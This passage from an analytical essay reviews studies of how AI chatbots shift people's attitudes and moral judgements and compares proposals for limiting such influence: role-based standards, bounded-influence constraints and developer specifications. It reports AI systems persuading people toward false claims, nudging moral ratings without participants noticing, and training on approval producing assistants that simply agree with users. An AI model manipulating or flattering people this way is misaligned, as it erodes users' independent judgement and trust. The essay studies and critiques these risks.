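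*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a larger drop in persuasive effect over time. The AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation but by only 1.9 points at follow-up, about a seventh as much. Human persuaders moved them by 7.3 points at first and had no detectable effect at follow-up. The AI also obtained more real donations to charity than professional canvassers. But when people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave.

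*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements grew over time. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. Participants then talked to a chatbot for five minutes about each of four acts. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For four other acts, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

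| Acts | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

*(The row for strictness covers the 26 people who had rated at least one act low enough. The other rows cover the 47 who returned after two weeks.)*

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is where random error would have moved their ratings anyway. Suppose nobody changed their mind, the average rating was 5.5, and first and second ratings correlated at .60. People who first gave 3.2 would then give 5.5 − 0.6 × 2.3 = 4.1 on average the second time, and people who first gave 7.5 would give 6.7. That would explain all of the fall and about 60% of the rise. Random error could also explain why the effect seemed to grow, because people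 remember a rating better after five minutes than after two weeks.

Neutral conversations are a poor check on this explanation, because the averages for those acts combine high and low first ratings, whose errors cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out. Even if they are right, the study measured judgements of particular acts. Someone who becomes more forgiving of a manager after a five-minute chat may still value fairness as much as she did before.

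Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the influence, but they did not ask participants directly. Other work gives more reason to worry that people can't tell good influence from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants persuaded psychology students just as well when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Students who received no feedback relied on a consistently unhelpful assistant as much as on a helpful one. Students began to tell the two apart only when they learned which answers had been right. Nobody provides that kind of feedback on questions about values.

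People also seem to prefer assistants that don't challenge their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 participants talked to assistants with various personalities and opinions, and found those that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Training a system on users' approval could therefore teach it to agree with them, which would make their existing views harder to change.

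Using an assistant can also change how much people want to use one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the change may have been brief. But developers profit from this preference, and a system that maximises use would tend to strengthen it.

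None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether years of daily use change anyone's values. But they do show that a system can influence people's preferences in practice, as Carroll and colleagues' model allows.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences misses those reasons and values. A single reward number also cannot represent someone like Ruth, who has not settled exactly how to trade animal welfare against taste. The paper suggests that models could use ranges or partial rankings for people like her.

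They think reward learning still works for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale. For anything broader, they propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, much as we expect a good teacher to do more than please the class. A homework tutor, for instance, might refuse to write an essay for a pupil who badly wants one.

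A written standard is useful when preferences are unstable because it can stay the same while a pupil's mood changes. People can also read it and object to it, which is hard to do with a reward function made of millions of numbers. Using such standards also gives the clearest answer to who decides which changes are legitimate, namely the people the system affects.

But those people would have to agree, and their opinions about standards depend on wording and discussion as much as other opinions do. Ontario's assembly and its voters could not agree on an electoral system, a simpler question than what an assistant owes its user. Even an agreed role would not settle every case, since some good assistants would order Alice her burger and others would remind her of what she had asked for.

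### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences but put limits on how a system may change them. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values. The system tries to improve a person's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** It should not set the layers against one another, for example by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
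- **Reflective endorsement:** The person should not, looking back at the end, wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** It should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

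Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob on its own, because the person looking back is Bob the conspiracy theorist, who approves of the change. The final-reward objective has the same weakness, so the other constraints have to make up for it. Epistemic integrity would probably protect Bob, because conspiracy theories are mostly false, but it would not help with a change of taste or ambition that involved no false beliefs.

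Bounded influence covers those changes. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and call the distance between them at time t Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose a reader's liking for long articles would have stayed at 60 out of 100, B is 20 and δ is 5. A news app that lowers her liking to 58 and keeps it there adds 2 to the total every week, so it breaks the limit in the eleventh week. An app that lowers it to 55 for four weeks and then lets it recover stays within both limits. The formula therefore restricts small lasting changes more than larger temporary ones. That seems right for manipulation, but it would also penalise a music teacher whose pupil came to love Brahms. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula uses it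 to limit the distance from the baseline, so the whole change could happen in one week.

The baseline matters even more than the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for a tutoring system might be what a human tutor would have achieved, rather than what would have happened without tuition. They accept that no intervention is a bad baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because a system that helped that person would count as influencing them too much. They leave open the choice of baseline, the limits and the measures of distance, and acknowledge that each involves a moral judgement. Unless someone else makes these choices, the designers will, though they will at least have to write them down.

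### What developers have published

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's AI systems should behave, prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. This rules out some methods of influence but doesn't specify which changes in a user would be good or bad.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to avoid flattery. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, and Claude can simply provide it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

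This is a standard for a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but a company wrote it instead of negotiating it with everyone affected. It also relies on idealised preferences, so it shares the difficulties of Railton's adviser. During a conversation, the system has to estimate what a person would endorse, usually from a few messages. If Alice asks for the burger, her assistant has to guess what she would think of that choice on reflection, and anything it says about her health will affect what she thinks.
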